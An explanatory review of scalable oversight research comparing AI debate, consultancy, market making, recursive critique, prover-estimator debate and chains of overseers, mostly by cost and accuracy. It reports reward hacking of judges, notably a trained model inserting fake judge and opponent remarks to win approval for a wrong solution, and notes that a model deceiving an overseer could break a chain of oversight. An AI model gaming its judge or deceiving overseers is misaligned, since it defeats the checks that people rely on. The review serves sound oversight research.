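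Debate's advantage here also depends on the random assignment of sides. Judges accepted about 84 percent of right advice and 63 percent of wrong advice, according to the published counts. At the same acceptance rates, consultancy would have matched or beaten debate if the consultant had been right more than about 70 percent of the time. The study shows that an opponent protects people from an adviser who is often wrong, but it doesn't show that debate is better than consulting an adviser who usually chooses the right side.

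Debate also made people's confidence more informative. The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

Each task took about 11 minutes. Since debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points, each additional correct verdict took roughly 160 minutes of human time. At a dollar a minute, that is 160 dollars, before counting the cost of the models. A model judge that read debates about the claims was right 69.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the people, and model judges prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent. The models may have known some of the facts from their training, but on these claims human judges cost more without improving accuracy.

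The NeurIPS version, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably close to 4.

### Little-known science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people each judged a single question, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

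The study's headline gain of 16 points comes from one group of 92 people. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it, so their answers at that point are two more tests of debate alone.

| What people read | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
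| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The headline gain of 16 points comes from the first debate group and is the largest of the three. When the three groups are combined, accuracy rises from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, or about 10 points. With 324 people, this estimate is more reliable than the headline figure and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison with consultancy is harder because the first debate group began 10 points less accurate than the consultancy group and so had more mistakes to correct. After reading, the debate group was nine points ahead, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. How often people changed their minds is more informative. In the first debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started with a wrong answer corrected it, and four of the 38 who started with a right one abandoned it. In the consultancy group, 16 of 39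 corrected a wrong answer, but 18 of 41 abandoned a right one. As in the COVID-19 study, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, but it led far fewer people to abandon correct answers.

After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, their average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

The researchers also divided the participants by whether they held a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the first debate group, people with a false belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, and those with a correct belief improved from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Debate therefore helped the misinformed more, though they still did worse than chance. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

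Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on the question they had answered before reading. This would be valuable if it held up, because one debate could improve several judgments, but the likely range for their accuracy after reading is 49 to 67 percent.

### Why people gained more than models

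The people and the weaker models contrasted in the study's title started from very different positions. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93 percent, while people were right about half the time. A debate could therefore do little to improve the models' accuracy, and most models were already far more accurate than people were after reading one. An overseer who only wanted correct answers to these questions would have done better to ask one of these models directly.

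To create more room for improvement, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. When told to believe something false, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The models may have been obeying the instruction rather than weighing the arguments, so these results are a poor guide to how a model that actually held a false belief would respond.

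Even with no assigned belief, the small model Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after it read debates. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 83.3 percent of the time when the case for the true statement came first, but only 42.4 percent when it came second. Such a judge responds largely to the order of the arguments, and better arguments would do little to fix that.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why people gained here but not in the 2022 experiments, where they had the source text. It also means the human result is closer to the hidden-story experiments than to a test of whether debate helps people follow reasoning beyond their ability. The researchers describe their questions as structurally simple, and no subject expert checked the statements.

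The study did not measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 knew the right answer, so it does not directly compare using human judges with deferring to the model. But since weaker models scored 85 to 93 percent unaided, asking Opus would almost certainly have been more accurate than relying on a person who read its debates. As with other experiments on honest models, the case for a human judge depends on situations in which the model might lie.

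### Three people instead of one

Adding judges is another way to spend human time. After the experiment, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three to test this. A majority vote in these groups was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8 percent before the debate and 65.3 percent after.

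This rise of 19 points measures the effect of debate on a panel, because the same three people voted before and after. The effect of adding judges is the panel's advantage over one person who has read a debate. Individuals in the three groups the panels were drawn from were right 58.6 percent of the time, so the two extra judges added about four points, or seven with confidence weights. With only 72 panels, either difference could be chance. But the four-point gain is close to what the voting formula predicts, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 58.6 percent of the time should be right 62.8 percent of the time.

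Adding more judges also did not make up for the absence of the debate. Before reading it, individual people were right slightly less than half the time, and panels that combined their answers were right even less often.

By these figures, a simple majority takes about 52 extra readings to produce each additional correct verdict, and a weighted vote takes about 30. A first reader is a much better use of time, because debate produces roughly one additional correct answer for every 10 people who read it. An overseer with a backlog of questions would therefore gain more by having the second and third readers judge debates on other questions. A panel makes more sense when there are few questions and each mistake is very serious.

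The study reports average pay of £16.93 an hour for the main debate group but not how long each judgment took. Each debate was at most 600 words long, which would take two to three minutes to read at ordinary speeds. Answering the questions would add to that, so a panel of three probably needs at least seven minutes of human time per verdict.

Group discussion took more time without improving accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to 10 minutes with a coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. For a group of three, this added nine to 30 minutes of human time, not counting the coordinator's. People who discussed the question with two models improved from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, or three more correct answers among 105 people.

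Filtering verdicts by the judge's confidence is an easier way to improve reliability, because it only requires asking judges for a number. When judges reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate, 75 percent of their individual verdicts were correct, compared with 61.3 percent of all verdicts. Only 27.6 percent of verdicts met this threshold, so an overseer would still need another way to settle the rest, such as having a second judge read them.

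Model panels followed a different pattern. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of seven copies of the same model, but it raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent for panels of seven drawn from different models and given different personas. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, mainly because correct majorities changed their answers.

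### People who already know the model's answer

The debate experiments usually hide which answer the model would give. In practice, a reviewer often sees that answer first and knows that the model is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how this knowledge affects people's judgment. Confirmation bias is people's tendency to favor information that supports what they already believe.

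Recchia and colleagues began by reanalyzing the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an assistant did about 10 points better than the assistant alone. On the MMLU exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. One might expect more messages before correct answers if questioning the assistant exposed its errors. They suggest that people may have followed a simpler strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

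The published accuracies are compatible with this explanation. People alone scored 57.2 percent on four-option questions, as they would if they knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed the rest at random. If they deferred to the assistant whenever they didn't know, it would have needed to be right on 57 percent of those questions for the pair to reach its score of 75.4 percent. The assistant's best accuracy over all the questions was 65.6 percent, so deferring in this way could account for the whole gain.

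This strategy works only while the overseer knows things that the model does not. It doesn't require the overseer to detect any errors in the model's reasoning.

The link between long conversations and wrong answers is weaker evidence than it first appears, because people ask more about hard questions. The explanation also fails for the other half of the 2022 experiment, where people had too little time to read the stories and so could not have known the answers. In that half, the reanalysis found no relation between conversation length and accuracy. People also scored 10 points higher than the assistant there, which remains evidence that they can check a model when they have a text to check it against.

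Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that people probably couldn't answer themselves. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions after chatting with a model. They were right 69 percent of the time, significantly below the model's own 75 percent. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The article gives no time per judgment for this experiment. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy where oversight is needed, in cases where the model was wrong.

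### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants took these steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each of two answers was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.
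3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.
5. They gave a final estimate.

The people with the research questions were right 73 percent of the time and those without them 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. At 20 minutes a question, the research took each participant about 16 hours, or about 1,700 hours for the whole group. The participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them.

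More troublingly, the research increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. When participants found no evidence against an answer, they often took that as confirmation. One who couldn't resolve a legal question accepted the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

The research helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they moved toward GPT-4's answer less strongly when it was wrong. But few changed their minds enough to reject a wrong answer, and a slightly smaller increase in confidence is of little use to an overseer who has to accept or reject an answer.

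Poor guidance probably contributed, because GPT-4 could not reliably direct people to its own errors. It was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, and experts thought only 39 percent of the research questions it suggested for those 12 would help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among the suggestions it marked as high priority, the share was 55 percent.

These results concern simple forms of help and people with little knowledge of the subject, and the researchers caution against applying them to oversight in general. The researchers did not test a full debate, which *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines, but their results raise the standard a debate has to meet. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a leading model that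 chose its own answer. The studies of COVID-19 claims and little-known science do not provide one, because both assigned the consultant a side to argue.

### Reserving people for unresolved disputes

If human time is expensive, it may be better to let the advisers settle what they can and leave only the rest to a person. Disagreement resolution, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2026, seems suited to this. Two advisers who gave different answers look for the specific point they disagree on, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then sees the whole discussion.

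All the judges in the experiments were models, so the study provides no evidence about people's accuracy or time. On the expert-level questions where the judges did no better than chance after standard debate, their accuracy averaged 62.1 percent after disagreement resolution and 57.0 percent after double consultancy. Always accepting the answer of the stronger adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent.

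The judge also had little to do. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the advisers agreed on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer on 605 of them. A person called in only for unresolved disputes would therefore have seen 12 questions, about 2 percent of the total. That would save nearly all the human time, but more than a third of the agreed answers were wrong, so the person would miss nearly all the mistakes. The method also assumes that both advisers are honestly looking for the truth. If one is not, the questions they agree on may be the ones that most need a person's attention.

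## Market-based and recursive schemes

In market making, a model learns to forecast the judge's final opinion. Recursive schemes break a hard judgment into smaller ones or have someone evaluate earlier judgments. Researchers have rarely compared these schemes with a simpler method on an equal budget. A study of recursive critique did, but the main tests of market making, prover-estimator debate and chains of overseers report no such comparison.

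### How market making works

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger proposed training two models, a predictor and an arguer, on the opinions of a human judge. Suppose the judge gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true. A striking piece of evidence would raise this to 40 percent, but the context of that evidence would bring it back down to 20 percent. Early in training, the process might go as follows:

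1. The predictor guesses that the judge will end up at 10 percent.
2. The arguer presents the evidence, because that moves the prediction furthest. The prediction rises to 40 percent.
3. The arguer now does best by presenting the context. The prediction falls to 20 percent.
4. No further argument moves the prediction, so the process stops.
5. The judge reads both arguments and settles on 20 percent.

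The predictor's reward depends on how close each prediction is to the judge's final opinion, and the arguer's reward depends on how far each argument shifts the prediction. With enough training, the predictor should give 20 percent as its first prediction. The developer then keeps only the predictor, so the finished system needs just one call per question.

The figures come from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), which uses them to show why one round is not enough. A seller of information who is paid according to how much it changes the buyer's mind earns more by leaving out context. The researchers extend market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts but call their oversight mechanism imperfect.

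Hubinger took the name from prediction markets, where people bet on whether something will happen. A trader who could influence the outcome would profit most by moving its probability as far as possible from the current price. If the price stops moving, it already reflects everything such traders could do. The analogy requires an arguer that cares only about the next shift, because one that planned ahead could collect more reward by releasing its information in small pieces.

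Hubinger expected the predictor to take account of every persuasive argument, whereas a debate covers only the best cases for two positions. But an opinion that no argument can change may still be wrong. A commenter on the proposal also objected that market making demands more of the judge. If the question is the sum of a million numbers and each argument can add only two of them, the two sides in a debate can narrow their dispute to a single addition in about 20 steps. A market-making judge needs about a million steps to reach the total from the arguments.

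One remedy is to let the arguer cite the predictor's answers for smaller parts of the list. This works for sums because the parts keep shrinking until the judge can check them. In other subjects, it may be unclear which question is simpler, and two false answers can support each other. For example, a predictor might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by its belief that "2 + 5 = 8", and vice versa.

### Tests of market making

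Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small version without the training steps and said it fell short of an evaluation. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, again by prompting already trained models. The same model played both predictor and arguer. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the arguer wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. It could therefore end just as the answer switched from no to yes, for instance from 0.42 to 0.58.

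The team tested 16 models on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two sets of moral judgments from the ETHICS benchmark. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the predictor's first answer to its last.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
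|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, five models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3, seven models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3, four models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Medium-sized Qwen models improved the most, by up to 20 points. The procedure lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's two open-weight models in eight of ten tests.

The full exchange takes five to 19 calls, while the first answer takes one. Extra calls can produce gains of this size without any market. In the school mathematics experiment by Huang and colleagues, a vote over nine answers scored 11.5 points higher than one answer. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than debate, but they don't give the scores or the rules of the debate they used.

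The experiment also left out the weaker judge and used only the predictor's own opinion, so it tested whether a model improves by arguing with itself. Hubinger's proposal was for the model to learn to forecast a less able overseer's considered opinion, and the experiment did not test whether it can.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment by many of the same researchers, with more traders. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on two-option TruthfulQA questions for three rounds. An agent bought shares in its answer whenever its confidence exceeded the price, and each purchase raised the price. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market needed about 30 model calls per question. Markets of five to 40 agents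 scored between 66.0 and 69.6 percent, no better than the single agent.

The agents mostly made the same mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Training on preferences, a usual step in building an assistant, seems to be part of the cause. In Tulu 3 8B, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The correlation between different model families was lower, at 0.40.

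A market may still limit the damage from dishonest agents, because moving a confident price is expensive. When nine of the ten agents were saboteurs, the market scored 59.6 percent and multi-agent debate scored 44.0 percent. With only one saboteur, debate scored higher, at 74.0 percent to the market's 67.6 percent.

### Splitting a question into parts

In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into parts and combines the model's answers to them, so the judge doesn't have to assess a whole answer. The model trained on these combined answers then helps with harder questions in the next round.

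Amplification requires the parts of a problem to be easier than the whole. If one person turns 100 + 100 into 2 × 100 and the next turns that back into 100 + 100, the process never reaches anything that someone can check. Christiano and colleagues (2018) used simple algorithmic problems, where it is clear which cases are smaller. Guan and Hou (2026) point out in *When Debate Fails* that amplification relies on people to split problems, and that they may be unable to split those beyond their own ability. Hubinger (2020) assesses amplification and recursive reward modeling in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, partly by whether they would be competitive to train and to use, which is also a question of cost.

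Errors accumulate across the parts. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 steps, and someone judges each step correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 judgments are correct is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The overseer therefore makes at least one mistake in a third of cases. Each judgment would have to be 99.5 percent reliable for the overseer to get all 20 right 90 percent of the time. Using the majority vote of three independent judges on every step would raise the chance of getting all 20 right from 67 to about 98 percent, at three times the cost. The improvement would be much smaller if the judges made the same mistakes, as the trading agents mostly did.

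How much this matters depends on the argument. If a conclusion requires only that a majority of 20 pieces of evidence hold, and most of them clearly do, misjudging one or two will not change it.

### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* tests the idea that criticizing a critique is easier than writing a critique. Two people answer a question. Two others each read both answers, write a critique and give their own answer. A fifth person reads everything and decides. Because this takes five contributions, the study compares it with two votes that also take five, one over five independent answers and one over three critiques of the same two answers.

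The participants were 32 graduates, and each of the five tests had 64 multiple-choice questions.

| Test | One answer | Vote over five answers | Vote over three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
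| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques beat the vote over five answers on every test, by an average of 4.5 points. Its average lead over three ordinary critiques was only 1.6 points, so most of the benefit came from the first level of criticism. One question is worth 1.6 points, and the differences on single tests could easily be chance. A third level, tried on two tests, scored 67.2 percent in English and 93.8 percent in mathematics. The best vote using equal effort scored 63.3 and 91.2 percent.

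The comparison is fair on effort, since the recorded times total 74 to 87 minutes per question for the critique of critiques and 73 to 92 minutes for five answers. The result suggests a good way for a group of people to pool their work, but it is weaker evidence about overseeing a stronger model because everyone involved had similar abilities.

In the part of the study closer to oversight, people made only the final judgment, and a model wrote everything before it. On a set of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B answered 63.3 percent correctly, and people working alone answered 43.8 percent correctly. People who judged the model's answers were right 68.8 percent of the time. Adding the model's critiques raised this to 70.3 percent, and adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6 percent. On English questions, the model scored 65.6 percent, and people scored 67.2 percent when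 judging its answers, 64.1 percent with critiques added, and 71.9 percent with critiques of critiques added. In all but one case, people did slightly better than if they had accepted a single answer from the model, but extra levels of critique brought no steady improvement. Each judgment took 15 to 25 minutes, and the study did not compare these results with a vote over the model's own answers.

Models did worse without people. In most settings, their critiques did little or no better than their first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right and one wrong answer, it chose correctly 55.5 percent of the time, and higher levels of critique did no better. When both answers were wrong, it found the right answer in only 1.1 percent of cases. Critiques beat a vote in some of the published tables, but those tables cover only questions that the model usually or often got wrong. This puts voting at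 a disadvantage, because when a model tends to get a question wrong, voting makes it wrong even more often.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a critique of critiques to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number that a program can compare with an answer key, so the team trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward depended on matching human experts' scores.

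Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if it invented the faults. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this second model's assessment, so inventing faults lowered the reward.

The second check raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 but did not change how accurately it scored the proofs. The quality figures also come from the second model, which the verifier had been trained to score well with.

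More reliable reasons let the team replace human labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the second model voted on every analysis that reported a fault. If the second model upheld enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no faults, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

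The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results took a lot of computing. For each hard problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, 4,096 analyses in total, and then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The case shows that a second level of criticism can work in large-scale training, but not how much of the success came from that level or whether using the same computing for additional ordinary analyses would have done as well.

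### Debating probabilities

In recursive debate, one side splits its claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack. This method is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. The opponent may lose to such an argument even when it knows there is an error somewhere in it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden to the side making the argument:

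1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

If the prover hides a flaw that nobody can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout, and the prover cannot show which of them is wrong.

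The protocol also rejects some sound arguments, because it accepts only stable ones, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A chain of 20 necessary steps is unlikely to qualify, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 98 percent lowers that of the conclusion to 67 percent. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. An earlier version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

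Guan and Hou tried to train Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play this game, using reinforcement learning on QuALITY questions. They trained the estimator to reduce the squared error of its probabilities, and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. A stronger model judged the final subclaims.

Neither role improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its errors fluctuated throughout training. The prover hardly changed from the original model, and its reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator estimated close to 50 percent at every level.

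Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training can fail to find a good strategy that exists in theory, which agrees with the objection by Lechner and colleagues. They do not think the result refutes the protocol. Their experiment cannot establish their further claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, because the models were small, the debates shallow and the rewards noisy. The prover also barely changed, so the experiment did not test how its incentives would shape its behavior. They describe two baselines with matched token and compute budgets, a model that answers directly and a conventional recursive debate, but report no scores for either.

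A later protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, may be easier to learn. The first debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to continue with or shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the relevant studies support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the studies as support. Bob can then pick a study at random from her two thirds and will find a miscounted one at least a quarter of the time. If she had said that 50 out of 99 studies support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob could object that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

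Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that the estimator has a good reply to each dishonest prover, on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does. The researchers argue that training is more stable in such games. They also prove that no protocol for these problems can need substantially less work without assuming more about how people make judgments.

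This can still take a lot of work. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim at each of three levels, one run has only a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie, and he needs 191 runs for a 95 percent chance. That is far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 parts three times, but each run ends with a human judgment. The theorem assumes that those judgments are always right. If people misjudged 2 percent of true claims, and one failed check lost the debate, an honest Alice would pass all 191 checks only about 2 percent of the time. The overseer would have to pay for second opinions on rejected claims.

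### Chains of overseers

In another form of recursive oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated when such a chain would work. They had models play four games, in which an overseer tried to find a hidden killer among the players (Mafia), judge a debate, detect a secret function in a program, or stop a fictional AI from escaping.

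The team used Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the overseen model's rating in a game is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A 400-point deficit in the game leaves the overseer about a 9 percent chance. The researchers then fitted lines that relate each model's rating in a game to its general ability, which they took from a public ranking. With a 400-point gap in general ability, and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were:

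| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden program function | 10.0% |
| AI escape | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap grows. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. More encouragingly, more able judges did better on TruthfulQA, and more able debaters were no harder to judge.

A chain makes each gap smaller but requires every step to succeed, so it helps when overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Suppose the final model is 1,000 points more able in general than the first overseer, but an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal ability. Overseeing the final model directly succeeds 9 percent of the time. With two equal steps, each succeeds 64 percent of the time and both succeed 41 percent. Five steps raise the total to 62 percent,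 and it starts to fall beyond six. Without the advantage, a chain lowers the chance of success. If the gap is 400 points, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time, but two steps succeed only 6 percent.

Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains from the fitted lines, without having models play out a whole chain. They treated the steps as independent and assumed that winning one game makes the next model trustworthy enough to serve as overseer. A model that deceived its overseer would break that assumption and could then approve every later model. They also left out cost when calculating the optimal number of steps. Five steps need five rounds of oversight, and probably five rounds of training, so a developer with a fixed budget might do better with fewer steps and more checking at each.

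## Debate as a way of training models

Most experiments on debate have only prompted finished models, which have not adapted to the particular judge that reads their answers. Training lets a model learn that judge's weaknesses, so an opponent that exposes the model's tricks could be more useful during training than these experiments suggest. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in 2024 but assigned each one an answer to defend. The main studies from 2026 let a proposer give its own answer and measure how often that answer is right.

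### How training against a fixed judge goes wrong

Every judge makes some mistakes, and optimization favors the answers that benefit from them. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers to a hard question are correct, and the judge scores these 0.70. Another 38 percent contain ordinary mistakes and score 0.30. The last 2 percent are wrong but contain something that fools the judge, and they score 0.95. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, then has these results:

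| Answers drawn | Average judge score | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 90% |
| 16 | 0.77 | 72% |
| 64 | 0.88 | 27% |

When a judge picks the best of several answers, a few extra answers are enough to weed out ordinary mistakes. With many more, the judge usually picks one of the rare answers that fool it. The judge's score keeps rising even after accuracy starts to fall, so it can't be used to tell when the fall begins. Training has a similar effect and can go further, because the model learns to produce misleading answers more often.

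A critic helps if it changes the ranking of the answers. For example, if its objections lower the scores of deceptive answers from 0.95 to 0.50 and leave correct answers at 0.70, drawing more answers no longer does harm. A critic that lowers every score by 0.20 makes no difference because the ranking stays the same.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics with verdicts from a weaker judge model as its only reward. The model began to write comments as if they came from the judge or from an opponent who was not taking part. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments, and by the 60 percent mark almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

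In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, one at a time, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model assumed that letter 9 was always still to come and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. The correct total is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point among the remaining letters. The model padded its solution with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the absent opponent), and the judge approved it.

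Tricks of this kind also carry over easily to new problems. When the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size, training against the judge still raised the reward on new problems, but training on correct answers improved results much less on new problems than on the training problems. The researchers suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

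### Simulating training with best-of-n

A training run is expensive, and its result depends on many settings. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, therefore approximated training by selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. For each question, they built a tree of possible debates:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers.
2. It wrote 50 critiques of each answer, always arguing that the answer was wrong.
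3. It wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates. Its score was the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.
5. The researchers calculated which critiques an optimized critic would choose, and then which answers an optimized proposer would choose in view of those critiques.

The tree needs 50 + 2,500 + 50,000 model calls, or about 52,500 per question. This cost about $500 for the debaters and $3 for the judge.

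Once the tree exists, nobody has to draw new samples to simulate stronger optimization. If N answers are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, best-of-n keeps the answer in position r with probability

(r / N)^n − ((r − 1) / N)^n

With 50 answers, the top one has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18 percent chance when n is 10.

The main test used 28 questions that Sonnet answered correctly at most 60 percent of the time. They were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With no critic, choosing answers by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic usually raised accuracy, and on the programming problems and proofs it did so by countering judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal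 raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. The general pattern was the same on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

Optimizing the critic made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, but one programming problem shows how it could matter. The task was to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. One critique tested the formula on a tree with two branches of length one, made an error and concluded that the formula was right. The judge then gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. Another critique correctly rejected the formula's result for that tree, 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. That critique gave the correct value as 4, although it is 5 (one step to the first tip,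 one step back, and three on average to reach the other tip).

A stronger critic helped in this way on five of the ten programming problems. On at least one problem, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy. The sample was too small to detect a modest average benefit.

According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. The comment put the advantage over simple voting at about 20 points. However, voting does badly on questions that a model usually gets wrong, and the main test used questions deliberately chosen to be hard.

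### Extra thinking instead of debate

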